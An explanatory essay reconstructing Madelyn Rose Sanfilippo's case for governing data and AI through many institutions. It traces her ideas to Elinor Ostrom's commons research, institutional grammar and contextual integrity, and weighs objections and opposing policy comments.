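# Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo's argument for governing AI and data through many institutions

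## Sanfilippo's position and its roots in Elinor Ostrom's work

Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo is an information scientist who studies who sets the terms for data, platforms and software, and how closely people follow those terms in practice. She argues that many actors govern data and artificial intelligence (AI) through written rules, social norms and everyday strategies, and that neither the state nor industry can do it alone. No single publication of hers appears to state the whole argument, so the version presented here is reconstructed from papers, edited books, policy comments and opinion pieces, most of them co-written. In this literature, "institution" means any shared prescription or practice that shapes what people do, from a statute to a habit.

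Sanfilippo takes her main concepts from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. As an undergraduate at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, she studied environmental studies and political science, among other subjects. She then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in information science at Indiana University, home of Ostrom's research centre, the Ostrom Workshop. After postdoctoral fellowships at New York University and Princeton, she moved to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where she is an associate professor. The School of Information Sciences' profile *Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo* lists her as an affiliate of the Ostrom Workshop.

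Sanfilippo's closest collaborators are three legal scholars: Brett Frischmann of Villanova University, Michael Madison of the University of Pittsburgh and Katherine Strandburg of New York University. They had published a framework for studying shared knowledge by 2010. Sanfilippo joined them in 2017, as Madison (2024) recounts in *Knowledge Commons Past, Present, and Future*, and now edits a Cambridge University Press book series with them. Her own contribution has mostly been to use the framework, with her co-authors, to study privacy, smart cities and misinformation.

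### Common-pool resources

Elinor Ostrom's work began with common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater basins. It is hard to keep people out of these resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that the users of such a resource would ruin it. He gave the example of a pasture open to all, where a herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding cows. Many scholars and officials concluded that such resources had to be privately owned or controlled by a government.

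Ostrom and her colleagues rebuilt this dilemma in the laboratory. Each of eight participants had *e* tokens to divide between a safe market, which paid a fixed return *w* per token, and a shared pool. Someone who put *x* tokens into the pool earned

w(e − x) + (x / X) · F(X)

where X is the whole group's investment in the pool and F(X) is the pool's total yield. Another token enlarges a player's own share of the yield, x / X, while most of the resulting fall in yield per token lands on the other seven. Game theory predicts that self-interested players will put in 8 tokens each, 64 in all, although they would earn considerably more at a total of 36. The participants did even worse than the prediction. When the experimenters let them talk to one another, they drew less from the pool and earned more, though nothing bound them to their promises.

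Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies and kept the small number that recorded the users, their rules and the condition of the resource. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take; the other 11 had no organisation at all. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well. Of the 12 run by government agencies, seven are listed as performing well, which does not match the 40 percent printed beside that count, but the farmers did better on either figure. The samples are small and drawn from whatever earlier researchers had chosen to write up. They support the claim that communities often avoid the tragedy of the commons, which was enough to refute the claim that they never can.

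Ostrom then looked for the specific rules that made the difference, but gave up because successful rules varied too much from site to site. The long-lasting systems did share broader features. Their boundaries were clear, users had a say in the rules, monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and government officials recognised the users' right to make their own rules. Where people did not know one another and could not communicate, the gloomy prediction held up fairly well. This makes her work harder to apply to data, since the people whose data a company pools are usually strangers. Madison responds that communities governing by norms can thrive without being small or homogeneous, and that researchers should investigate the role of size.

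### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance means governance by many partly independent centres of decision-making whose authority overlaps. The idea came out of a debate about American cities in the 1950s, when reformers complained that metropolitan areas had "too many governments and not enough government" and wanted to merge the counties, towns and special districts into one large unit. The political scientists Vincent Ostrom (who later married Elinor) and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout challenged this view in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They argued that different public services suit different scales, so having many separate authorities might be a sensible arrangement. They treated it as an empirical question whether these authorities work as a system, which depends on whether they take account of each other as rivals, make contracts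 and joint ventures, or bring their conflicts to a central body. They also conceded that competition and collaboration between governments can do harm, and may then call for a central decision for the whole area.

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea on police forces, which reformers expected to improve with size. They studied Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. No large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across the range of indicators. Metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments dealt directly with the public, and when only a few suppliers provided radio communication and crime laboratories. These results support matching a unit's size to its task rather than always preferring small units.

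Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, traced the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi and defined the concept more precisely. In a polycentric system, many offices hold limited shares of the authority to make, enforce and change legal relationships, and no single set of decision-makers dominates the rest, whereas in a monocentric system one office has the final monopoly over that authority. He argued that polycentric systems perform well when each unit matches the reach of the service it provides, when units cooperate where joint action benefits them, and when they have somewhere to settle their conflicts, but that they are not inherently efficient. He also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general system of rules within which the separate centres adjust to one another, so on his account many centres still need shared law above them.

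### The IAD framework

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues developed the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework to compare cases as different as police forces and fisheries. It lists things to look for in each case and makes no predictions of its own. A groundwater basin that Ostrom studied early in her career illustrates how the framework works. The basin was on the California coast, and users had pumped out so much water that seawater was moving in.

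The analyst describes the resource first: here, a basin that many wells draw on and that salt can spoil. Next come the attributes of the community, in this case private water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents, with whatever history and trust they have between them. Then the analyst looks for the rules-in-use, the prescriptions and practices that actually guide conduct, which may differ from what stands on paper. (Ostrom and Sue Crawford later devised an "institutional grammar" for sorting these into rules, norms and strategies.)

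The resource, the community and the rules-in-use together shape an action arena, a recurring situation in which actors interact. The analyst identifies the actors, their positions, what each can do and knows, how much control they have over the outcome, and what they stand to gain or lose, much as a game theorist does when specifying a game. The California water users met each month in a private water association, faced each other in court, and lobbied the legislature. Elinor Ostrom observed that the same people, with the same falling water table, behaved quite differently in these different arenas.

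Over time the interactions settle into patterns, and these patterns change all three starting conditions for the next round. Less pumping would change the basin. If the users kept their bargains for a few years, that would change how much they trust each other. The users also changed their own rules when they went to the legislature, and eventually to the voters, to sponsor a special district for replenishing the water.

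The framework includes evaluating outcomes but provides no standard for doing so. Researchers studying forests and fisheries could usually assume that the resource should last, but it is much less obvious what would count as success with information.

### What the GKC framework changes

The Governing Knowledge Commons (GKC) framework of Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg keeps Ostrom's action arena, rules-in-use and feedback, but changes the assumptions about what people share. A knowledge commons is community governance of shared information, data or knowledge. Unlike timber, information is usually still there after someone uses it, so overuse is no longer the expected problem.

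In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a paper Sanfilippo co-wrote, Madison, Frischmann and colleagues (2022) argue that a resource that never runs out can still need governing. They say that overuse is only one of the problems that sharing creates, and that abundance brings others, such as information overload and misinformation. They add that artificial scarcity is a poor remedy. Copyright restricts copying so that authors and publishers will produce more works, mostly without regard to which works society gets. This is a persuasive case for some kind of governance, but it does not yet show that communities should do the governing.

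Information also differs from a lake because people produce it, often the same people who govern it. Madison studied Galaxy Zoo, a project in which thousands of volunteers sorted galaxies in images from a sky survey. The volunteers came to think of themselves as scientists as they made this shared resource, so the project produced a community along with a dataset. It was less spontaneous than it looked, since it began with an Oxford doctoral student who had more images than he could classify, and the research leaders continued to play an important part in running it. Madison therefore drops the IAD framework's emphasis on individuals calculating their interests, and gives weight to history, culture and the stories a community tells about itself.

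Information can also concern people who had no part in producing it. A genetic database, for example, reveals something about the relatives of everyone in it. Researchers using the GKC framework therefore ask whether members accept the rules and also look for affected groups that have no voice in governance. Sanfilippo's work on privacy starts from this point and combines the framework with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as a flow of information that suits its social context.

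In the GKC framework, "commons" refers to a way of governing, and a community may set terms on who can contribute material, who can see it and when to destroy it. A network of clinics that shows patient records only to approved researchers can be a knowledge commons. Readers often take the word to mean open access, and Madison notes that critics of copyright and patent law use it for the public domain, the stock of works that nobody owns. The confusion also appears in Sanfilippo's own discipline. Uba and Sanfilippo (2025), in *Governing knowledge commons in information science*, reviewed 45 English-language articles and found some that used the term for any open resource, or for a library room with computers in it.

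The term "commons" does not imply approval. Madison points out that cartels also share knowledge among their members and that community rule can turn into vigilantism. He insists that the framework is neither a theory nor a prescription, which limits how far it can support Sanfilippo's argument. A case study can show that many actors govern a dataset and how well they manage it, but the claim that many actors *should* govern it needs a further premise about what good governance is.

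### Polycentricity in Sanfilippo's own texts

In *Governing the Digital Commons* (2026), a two-page introduction to a group of conference papers, Sanfilippo, Frischmann and colleagues describe commons governance as "polycentric, with many centers of decision-making", but they don't argue for this view. By a digital commons they mean data or knowledge that people produce together over a network, along with the community that forms as they do so. Wikipedia is one example, and a Facebook group for an obscure hobby may be another. Sanfilippo and colleagues distinguish two layers of difficulty, deciding how to handle the knowledge itself and communicating and coordinating well enough to produce any governance at all. Madison, who makes the same distinction, calls the second task the governance of governance.

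The papers they introduce are largely about failure. Koltan, Magoon and Yates examine the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a company that sold genetic tests to consumers and held their data. Kaushik and Sanfilippo study AI-generated content in social media advertising, where platforms and outside advertising producers leave loopholes that let scams and deepfakes reach teenagers and young adults. Sanfilippo therefore uses "polycentric" first to describe how governance is arranged, and only then to recommend an arrangement. Several centres can share a problem and still fail to solve it, as one would expect from Vincent Ostrom's conditions when the centres cooperate little and users have nowhere to take a dispute.

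It is less clear that these arrangements are polycentric in his sense. Sanfilippo and her co-authors describe a conflict between decision-makers with commercial interests and the users and data subjects whom poor governance may harm. If a platform company can overrule every community it hosts, those communities decide things only with its permission, and one set of decision-makers dominates. Madison uses a looser definition, which requires multiple centres of power in a system-level equilibrium but not formal independence. Most platforms would meet it. But the looser definition also gives users less protection, because a centre that exists only as long as a company allows it can hardly restrain that company. *Governing the Digital Commons* leaves open how independent a centre has to be.

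Cities fit the stricter idea more easily, since their agencies, councils and neighbourhood bodies often have some authority of their own. One part of *Governing Smart Cities as Knowledge Commons*, the 2023 volume that Sanfilippo edited with Frischmann and Madison, covers coordination among separate urban authorities. There, Natalie Chyi and Dan Wu study community land trusts, which hold land on behalf of a community, in Washington, Boston and San Francisco. They find that governance becomes more efficient when organisations share information. The book treats AI as one of the technologies cities use. In the closing chapter, *Conclusion*, Frischmann, Madison and Sanfilippo (2023) write that cities building surveillance, AI and automation into their infrastructure need "trusted governance and engaged citizens" as well as technology. The School of Information Sciences (2023) reports that the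 editors also planned to help communities think through such decisions.

Uba and Sanfilippo propose using the framework to study generative AI by comparing how communities cope with text and images of uncertain origin. They expect some fields to accept AI-generated material and others to restrict it.

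## How rules, norms and strategies are told apart

To compare how communities handle data or AI, a researcher has to find out which prescriptions people follow and why. Sanfilippo and her co-authors use two tools for this, Crawford and Ostrom's institutional grammar and Nissenbaum's contextual integrity.

### Rules-in-use

Ostrom (2005) contrasts rules-in-use with rules-in-form, which are worded as rules but are unknown to participants and do not affect their behaviour. A prescription is in use only if the people it concerns share it, though they may follow it from habit and find it hard to put into words.

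Written law can also be a rule-in-use. In *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, the legal scholar Cole (2017) complains that studies in Ostrom's tradition have neglected written law, and he distinguishes three ways it relates to practice. In one, the law is the working rule, such as the requirement that a US president be at least 35. In another, the law combines with a norm. American drivers commonly go about five miles per hour over the posted limit, so predicting their speed requires knowing both the limit and the habit.

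Other laws have no visible effect. In Shasta County, California, the law required ranchers to fence their cattle in on some land and their neighbours to fence cattle out elsewhere. Robert Ellickson found that residents mostly ignored both rules and shared the costs in a neighbourly way, and that even local lawyers did not know the law. Cole says nobody has established how common each relation is. He also warns against assuming that unwritten norms are better than laws, since racist norms in the American South defeated constitutional rights for generations.

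### The parts of an institutional statement

Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), sort institutional statements into rules, norms and shared strategies. The type depends on which of five parts a statement contains. Suppose that a university adopts the following sentence, which is invented for illustration:

*Teaching staff must not enter identifiable student records into an outside company's chatbot unless the data protection office has approved it, or else the university will suspend their access to the records system.*

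| Part | What it specifies | In the invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who the statement applies to | Teaching staff |
| Deontic | Whether they must, must not or may act | Must not |
| Aim | The action or outcome | Enter identifiable student records into an outside company's chatbot |
| Conditions | When, where and how it applies | Unless the data protection office has approved it |
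| Or else | The sanction for breaking it | Suspension of access to the records system |

The sentence is a rule when it has all five parts. If the university drops the threat of suspension, the sentence becomes a norm: "Teaching staff must not enter identifiable student records into an outside company's chatbot unless the data protection office has approved it." If the university also drops "must not", the sentence becomes a strategy, which has only attributes, aim and conditions: "Teaching staff keep identifiable student records out of outside companies' chatbots unless the data protection office has approved it."

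The strategy describes what staff do and expect one another to do. A lecturer may follow it only because she thinks it wise. Under the norm, she would also think that a colleague who pasted in the records had done something wrong. Ostrom advises field researchers to listen for when people stop talking about the best thing to do and start talking about what people must do. Ostrom's own example of a strategy is that the person who placed a phone call calls back if the line drops.

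Some parts of a statement have default values. A statement that names nobody applies to every member of the group, and one that gives no conditions applies always and everywhere. Deleting the clause about approval would therefore turn the university's sentence into a total ban.

"May" is harder to interpret than "must". If a university wrote "staff may use an approved chatbot", staff would have permission to use one, but they would have a right to use one only if someone else had a duty to make that possible. Ostrom's example is the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which gave the US government the duty to ensure that African Americans could vote.

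Later researchers added a sixth part, the object, which is the thing acted upon. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, explains that this makes it easier to code statements reliably. In the invented sentence, the object is the student records, which the five-part version counts as part of the aim.

### When nobody applies the sanction

For Ostrom, a sentence with "or else" in it is a rule only if a collective decision set the sanction, another rule or norm permits or obliges someone to impose it, and someone has the task of watching for violations. A village or a club can meet these requirements without help from the state. Each rule therefore depends on other rules or norms, and the last enforcer in the chain may act only from duty or self-interest.

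Suppose that the university has given its data protection office the job of checking and the power to suspend people, but that the office has never done either. A game that Crawford and Ostrom analysed helps to show what might still hold staff back. Two players each receive *c* if both cooperate, but a player who cheats while the other cooperates receives 1, which is more. In simplified notation, a player expecting the other to cooperate will do so too if

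i + p(M) · e + p(S) · f > 1 − c

Here *i* is the combined weight of pride in complying and guilt at cheating, and *e* is the weight of other people's praise and blame. p(M) is the chance that someone is watching, p(S) is the chance of punishment, and *f* is the size of the fine. If p(S) is zero, the fine has no effect, however large it is. Conscience still counts, and colleagues' opinions count to the extent that colleagues are likely to notice. The monitor needs a motive too. When everyone complies, there are no offenders to catch, so a monitor rewarded only for catching them will stop looking.

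The university's written ban could therefore accompany several different rules-in-use. Staff have a norm if they think pasting in records is wrong, and a strategy if they avoid it only because it seems imprudent. They might also paste in records after deleting the names, treating the ban much as drivers treat the speed limit. A researcher has to watch staff and talk to them to find out which of these is happening.

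Cole argues that there is no objective point at which a rule becomes so weakly enforced that it stops being a rule. A sanction that has gone unused can still be applied. A court would uphold a ticket for driving three miles per hour over the limit, whatever other drivers do, and the university could suspend one lecturer for something that the whole department does. If the office *may* suspend offenders, rather than *must*, it can choose whom to suspend, and it keeps this power even while the ban goes unenforced.

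### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity describes the flow of information that such a rule governs by its subject (the person the information is about), sender, recipient, type of information, and transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). In the university example, a lecturer sends a student's marks to a chatbot company, perhaps on the understanding that they stay confidential. On this account, no type of information is private in itself, and the same marks could go to an external examiner without anyone objecting.

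Nissenbaum at first treats a new practice as a violation if it breaks the established norms of its context. She then considers how it affects values such as autonomy and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. A chatbot that greatly improved teaching might justify changing the norm, if it did not harm students in other ways.

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg point out in *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons* that Nissenbaum takes the origins of these norms as given. In a chapter first published in 2018, they treat transmission principles as a kind of rule-in-use. A researcher can then classify the principles with the grammar before asking where they came from, who made them and whether the process was legitimate. They also extend the analysis from how information passes to how people exploit it. For the university, that would include whether the chatbot company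 may train its models on the records.

Chase McCoy and Kyle Jones studied a real case of this kind for the same book, in which a university's institutional researchers used student data. Law, university policy and the researchers' shared ethical commitments governed the data. Students took no direct part in governing it, and its use did not depend on their consent. Such a data flow could satisfy every established norm on campus, and people would notice that students had been left out only if they asked who had made the norms.

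Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe (2022), in *GKC-CI*, combine the Governing Knowledge Commons framework with contextual integrity. They want designers of privacy technology to consider which practices users accept, what influences users' views and behaviour, and how norms change. The two frameworks fit together fairly easily. Types of information in contextual integrity correspond to the resource in the commons framework. Senders, recipients and subjects correspond to members of the community, and transmission principles correspond to rules-in-use.

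In the invented sentence, the grammar identifies the lecturer as the person who must obey, and the student appears only in the description of the records. Contextual integrity makes the student's place explicit, but a principle such as "in confidence" is recorded the same way whether the person who breaches it loses their job or faces no consequence. A researcher who uses both can record whom a flow concerns and what consequence, if any, backs up the expectation.

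The correspondence is less exact when the data is about an outsider. A student whose marks reach a chatbot company is part of the data flow but hardly a member of any community that governs it. The commons framework includes a question about affected groups that have no say, which covers such cases.

In a chapter of the same book, Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe applied contextual integrity to the governance of internet-connected devices. They surveyed the public about privacy and compared the answers with how commercial suppliers handle the data. For some groups of users, the two differed widely, which they take as evidence that current governance fails to account for the people the data describes. They also looked at how users share what they know about where their data goes and how to limit its collection. These users were developing strategies, as the grammar defines them, but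 the suppliers still set the terms.

The survey is good evidence that suppliers disregard what some users expect, but weaker evidence about which rules would work. People do not always act on the privacy preferences they state, and the groups differed, so a rule that satisfied one group might not satisfy another.

### Fourteen earlier cases

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg tried out their approach on 14 case studies by other researchers. They chose studies that used the IAD or GKC framework and involved personal information in a broad sense. Most came from two edited volumes, one on knowledge commons and one on medical commons, and the rest came from the Ostrom Workshop's digital library. The cases include nineteenth-century newspaper editors, the US Congress and biobanks.

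They used the institutional grammar to sort each community's prescriptions into strategies, norms and rules. They coded the privacy concerns behind these using the legal scholar Daniel Solove's classification, which covers the collection, processing and dissemination of information and the invasion of people's lives and decisions. They then compared the cases by where the institutions came from and found three patterns.

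In two public-driven cases, institutions developed over time among the participants, and anyone could join. In one of them, Galaxy Zoo, publications in the archive are not for commercial use, but the consortium that organises the project reserves the right to make exceptions. The volunteers strongly oppose such exceptions and enforce a stricter ban among themselves, so the rule-in-use now differs from the written one.

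Ten cases were member-driven, meaning their institutions emerged from democratic processes in a bounded group. In the Sentinel Initiative, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the safety of medical products. The FDA has far more power than the other participants, but the organisations that hold the data keep almost complete control of it and share only aggregated results with the agency. Sentinel's members are organisations, so a member-driven commons can still leave out the patients whose records it uses. The Rare Disease Clinical Research Network does include patient advocacy groups in governing research.

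In the remaining two cases, a powerful subset of participants imposed the institutions. One is genome commons, which pool genetic data for research. Public funders require researchers to contribute what they produce, the US National Institutes of Health forbids them to identify individuals from the data, and those who misuse it can lose their membership.

The authors found few work-arounds in the imposed commons, although people in the other two groups often bent the rules. Some Wikipedia contributors reveal who they are to prove their expertise, despite a norm of anonymity, and some patients in an online innovation community pass information to drug companies despite the platform's protections. The authors suggest that work-arounds were rare in the imposed commons because rigid structures leave little room for informal practice. The original researchers, who were not studying privacy, may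 also never have looked for quiet evasion.

The authors describe this last pattern as imposed "from leadership or platforms", but public funding shaped both of its cases, and neither belonged to a platform company. They suggest that Facebook communities might fit, and note that nobody had yet studied one with the GKC framework. Sanfilippo and Strandburg later examined three political movements that organised on Facebook: the Day Without Immigrants, the March for Science and the Women's March. Organisers, other participants and the platform's design all shaped how these movements handled personal information. This supports Sanfilippo's description of governance as the work of many actors, but does not show that those actors had comparable power.

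The coding is less strict than the grammar requires. The authors call Galaxy Zoo's ban on commercial use an informal rule because offenders face social exclusion, but McGinnis holds that social sanctions do not count as an "or else" when nobody has the position of enforcer. On his reading, the ban would be a norm. The published rules also include "Decisions are made by those who provide the commons platform", which contains neither a "must" nor a sanction. This loose coding weakens the finding that imposed commons run mainly on rules while public ones rely more on strategies and norms. It matters little for the three patterns, which depend on who made the institutions.

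Sanfilippo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited to what earlier researchers observed. They also repeat an earlier study's mistaken claim that Wikipedia is not for commercial use, which its licence allows. They note that the published cases lean towards successful commons and that the original researchers had no questions aimed at legitimacy, so failures of legitimacy are probably under-represented. They call the analysis exemplary rather than representative and expect further cases to reveal other patterns. The finding that ten of the 14 cases were member-driven therefore doesn't show how often members govern the data they share.

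## Why neither the state nor industry should govern alone

Put together from several texts, Sanfilippo's argument that many actors should govern AI runs as follows:

1. Law, social norms, markets and technical design already govern technology together.
2. They change at different speeds and apply in different jurisdictions, which leaves gaps and conflicts.
3. What counts as proper use of a technology depends on the context.
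4. Companies left to govern themselves neglect the people their products affect.
5. Governance therefore needs several layers and kinds of actor, public authority among them.

The first two premises come from a chapter she wrote with Liu in 2023. The third comes from her work on contextual integrity and appears again in her group's policy comments. She states the fourth most bluntly in a 2024 opinion piece. She states the conclusion, as it applies to misinformation, in an article with Zhu and Yang that same year. The order of the premises and the "therefore" are a reconstruction.

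### From four modes of governance to several actors

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that software code regulates people much as law does. Sanfilippo and Liu build on his argument in *Governing Privacy as Contexts Overlap during Crisis*, a chapter that Sanfilippo's research group, the Governance Lab on Sociotechnical Systems, quotes on its website. They describe governance as both a hierarchy of institutions and "an assemblage of laws, norms, markets, and architecture", where architecture means technical design.

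When a fake video shows a celebrity recommending a bogus investment, fraud law forbids the scam, and users who recognise it may warn one another. But if the platform earns money by showing the video as an advertisement, it has a financial incentive to keep doing so. The platform's design determines who sees the video and whether it carries a label. Design also governs access to AI models. Garrido-Merchán notes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer can release a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or let people use the model only through a controlled interface.

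These four modes cover more than the strategies, norms and rules of the institutional grammar. A price or a piece of code makes an action expensive or impossible without prescribing anything, even for someone who has never heard of it. The first premise is hard to dispute in this form, but it leaves open how much each mode matters.

Sanfilippo and Liu then argue that regulation is often path-dependent, with earlier decisions limiting later ones, while technology changes fast and other forms of governance are less entrenched. This mismatch produces gaps, unintended consequences and harm to outsiders, all of which get worse when information crosses borders. They were writing about privacy during the Covid-19 pandemic, but *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI policy. It notes that the European Union's AI Act treats an AI system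 sometimes as a product, sometimes as infrastructure and sometimes as an intermediary. It also cites an MIT mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on the deployment and monitoring of AI systems, after developers have already made the main design choices.

A gap between authorities can be a reason to merge them, as reformers of American cities concluded in the 1950s. The third premise is an argument against merging them. If proper use differs between a clinic, a classroom and a dating site, a single rule-maker will either write rules too general to guide anyone or need a great deal of local knowledge. Sanfilippo's example is LinkedIn, where people post expecting a professional network to be trustworthy. The company has used their data to train an AI coaching service that it sells to paying members. People might not object to the same use on a site they had joined to help build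 a coaching tool.

Sanfilippo's most direct argument is against leaving companies to govern themselves. In *Dealing with false facts* (2024), she argues that users cannot meaningfully consent to ever-changing terms of service unless they know what will happen to their posts and the record of their behaviour. She quotes Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, who said that platforms know frightening and outrageous content brings them engagement and revenue. "Market-driven regulation is failing us," she writes. An opinion piece can only assert this, but the claim assumes only that much of the harm falls on people whose displeasure costs the company little, not that companies are malicious.

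*Governing Misinformation* (2024), by Sanfilippo, Zhu and Yang, states this conclusion most fully and summarises their review of 277 peer-reviewed publications. They argue that no single law or platform policy will be enough, and that community norms, platform design, regulation and the incentives to produce and promote false content have to be aligned. Very few of the publications proposed such combinations, and they consider those few the most robust. Because there were so few, this is better read as a judgement about proposals than as a measured advantage.

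Sanfilippo's five premises make a stronger case against industry governing alone than against the state doing so. Corporate neglect rules out self-regulation fairly directly. The only objections to the state are that law is slow, limited by borders and distant from local contexts, and a government could address part of this by giving hospitals, schools and banks separate regulators. The argument therefore supports a state with several specialised regulators just as well as it supports a role for communities. To justify including communities, Sanfilippo needs to add that the people affected know things about their own context that no official will know, or that they have a right to a say. Her work on legitimacy suggests that they have this right, but it is not among the five premises.

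### What she asks of the state

Sanfilippo's policy work calls for more regulation, although she draws on Ostrom, who is known for studying fishers who governed themselves. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, asked the public how to make AI systems accountable. Kilhoffer, Nikolich, Sanfilippo and Zhou submitted a comment asking for federal rules against discrimination and audits of AI systems, and they wanted both to be "contextual". They also wanted enforcement, so that someone would remedy harms as well as measure them.

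Under a contextual approach, a federal agency might require audits of both hiring tools and essay-grading tools, but the auditors would presumably ask different questions about each. The argument thus lets a central authority impose a duty while the local setting determines what that duty requires. Her group has since sent comments on the misuse of dual-use foundation models (general-purpose AI models with both useful and harmful uses) and on research that uses pervasive data.

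*Dealing with false facts* divides the work further. Policymakers should regulate AI and social media and strengthen consumer protection. Individuals should report false content, because a post that several people flag is more likely to reach a human moderator. Communities should coordinate their reports and steer recommendation systems through what they engage with, and professionals should promote reliable sources. Sanfilippo's hopeful example is Taylor Swift's fans, who organised to bury and take down obscene fake images of the singer. But few victims of deepfakes have millions of fans, so the example supports regulation more than reliance on communities.

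In reply to the same NTIA inquiry, Chilson and Rinehart (2023) of the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University use Ostrom's vocabulary for nearly the opposite purpose. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, they say that software already has a "polycentric" system of accountability, made up of consumer, business, reputational and financial markets and backed by general laws and norms. In their account, most of this accountability comes from companies losing disappointed customers to rivals.

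Chilson and Rinehart accept that markets can fail when buyers know much less than sellers, or when a transaction affects outsiders. They call such failures exceptions, and they ask a government to show, before it intervenes, that the failure is real or likely, that its remedy would help, and that the benefits exceed the costs. They warn that mandates can encourage box-ticking and shut out small competitors.

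Both sides therefore accept that laws, norms and markets govern together, but they disagree about which should be the default. The choice depends largely on whom a company answers to, which for Chilson and Rinehart is primarily its customers. But the person whose face appears in a deepfake is not a customer of whoever made it, and neither is an artist whose drawings a company used for training. Most of Sanfilippo's cases involve harm to outsiders like these, so they fall under the exception that Chilson and Rinehart allow. Their default is more plausible for software that one well-informed business sells to another.

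They do raise a difficulty for one of her remedies, transparency. They cite an experiment in which simpler privacy disclosures changed neither what users understood nor how much they were willing to share. If that result holds generally, transparency will not produce the meaningful consent Sanfilippo wants. The result also weakens their own case, since they count transparency among the ways customers discipline companies.

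### Two studies of generative AI

Sanfilippo has co-written two studies that look for gaps in the governance of AI-generated material. In *Governing Manipulative and Synthetic Content on Social Media Platforms* (2026), Kaushik and Sanfilippo consider advertisements, including deepfake scams, that reach people aged 13 to 20. They use the combined commons and contextual-integrity framework to compare how the written policies of social media platforms, developers of the underlying AI models, and services that produce advertisements with AI define and limit the use of generative AI in advertising.

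They found that the policies lack enforceable rules on generative AI and are especially weak in protecting young people. A single advertisement may involve all three kinds of company. One supplies the model, another makes the advertisement and a third displays it, so each can leave the checking to the others. In *Digital trust, safety, and privacy in the age of emerging technologies*, a dissertation that Sanfilippo co-directed, Kaushik (2025) adds that platforms' policies vary too much to show any consensus on ethical use.

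All of this concerns written rules, which a platform may not follow in practice. It may remove a deepfake scam under its ordinary fraud policy even if it has no clause about AI, or ignore the scam despite a strict clause. The three groups in Kaushik and Sanfilippo's study are also all companies. Their finding is good evidence that several private centres can leave a gap between them, which supports the premise about self-regulation, but it is not evidence of how much a public regulator would improve matters.

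The other study concerns Sora, OpenAI's system that generates video from written descriptions. In *'Sora is incredible and scary'*, Zhou, Choudhry and colleagues (2025) gathered 292 comments on four popular X posts in early 2024, when OpenAI had shown sample videos but had not yet released the product. Of these, 139 were on OpenAI's own post, 93 on a technology influencer's post, 39 on a comparison of Sora with the image generator Midjourney, and 21 on an artist's complaint that Midjourney had copied her work. The researchers left out comments with little content, such as "This is great", and sorted the rest by theme.

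Commenters worried about creative jobs, faked evidence in court, pornography and election propaganda. Some distrusted OpenAI because it pursued profit and had kept the project secret. When someone asked who had approved the use of people's content for training, others replied that the users had, by accepting the terms of service. That reply illustrates a gap between centres, because it treats a contract with one company, which hardly anyone reads, as settling what a different company may do with the material.

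Some commenters wanted the law to require labels on AI-generated content, with extreme penalties for leaving them off. Others replied that people would crop the labels out, that legislation takes too long, or that education would work better. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless recommend watermarks, which would place the burden on developers rather than on users with little technical knowledge. They also suggest applying existing laws on discrimination, obscenity and child protection, extending accessibility standards to AI, and testing regulations as they go. Their case for accessibility standards is only loosely connected to the comments.

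Zhou and colleagues praise watermarking as a "centralized compliance mechanism" that makes enforcement easier. Sanfilippo and her co-authors are evidently willing to put a duty in one place when that is convenient. The weakness the commenters saw remains, because a duty on developers does little about users who later remove the watermark.

The researchers chose the posts and comments by hand, and early replies may have influenced later ones, so the study can't be used to estimate how many people hold any of these views. The complaint that law is too slow is only evidence of what some people believe about law. The study does show that people outside the companies had noticed specific problems, and were disagreeing about the remedies, before the product was on sale. This gives some support to involving them early.

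### Objections to polycentric AI governance

No critic appears to have answered Sanfilippo by name, so these objections are to polycentric AI governance in general.

One objection is that few actors govern AI in any meaningful sense. Garrido-Merchán observes that developers train the most advanced models on clusters of specialised chips that only a handful of firms and states can obtain. If so, norms and local rules may operate only where those firms permit. In reply, he points to arrangements outside both market and state control. Members of data cooperatives own the data they pool. The US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC provide publicly funded computing, and the BigScience collaboration trained an openly licensed language model on public supercomputers. These are real centres of decision-making, but Garrido-Merchán lists the shortage of computing power among their main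 constraints.

Concentration therefore weakens the argument's descriptive premise more than its conclusion. It is a reason to want public authority, which can compel a large company when a cooperative can't, and which can supervise a few developers more easily than many. Concentration is a worse problem for Chilson and Rinehart, whose argument relies on customers being able to leave and who wrote in 2023 that there was no evidence of concentrated market power in AI.

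A second objection is that if harm slips through gaps between authorities, adding authorities should create more gaps and give each authority others to blame. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also complain that AI rules are fragmented across data protection, product safety, competition and other fields, with no common account of who is responsible for what. Yet they propose a federal, polycentric system, modelled on the constitutional separation of powers, with checks and balances among people, states, enterprises and the most capable AI systems. They treat these AI systems as a fourth kind of actor because of the power the systems exercise.

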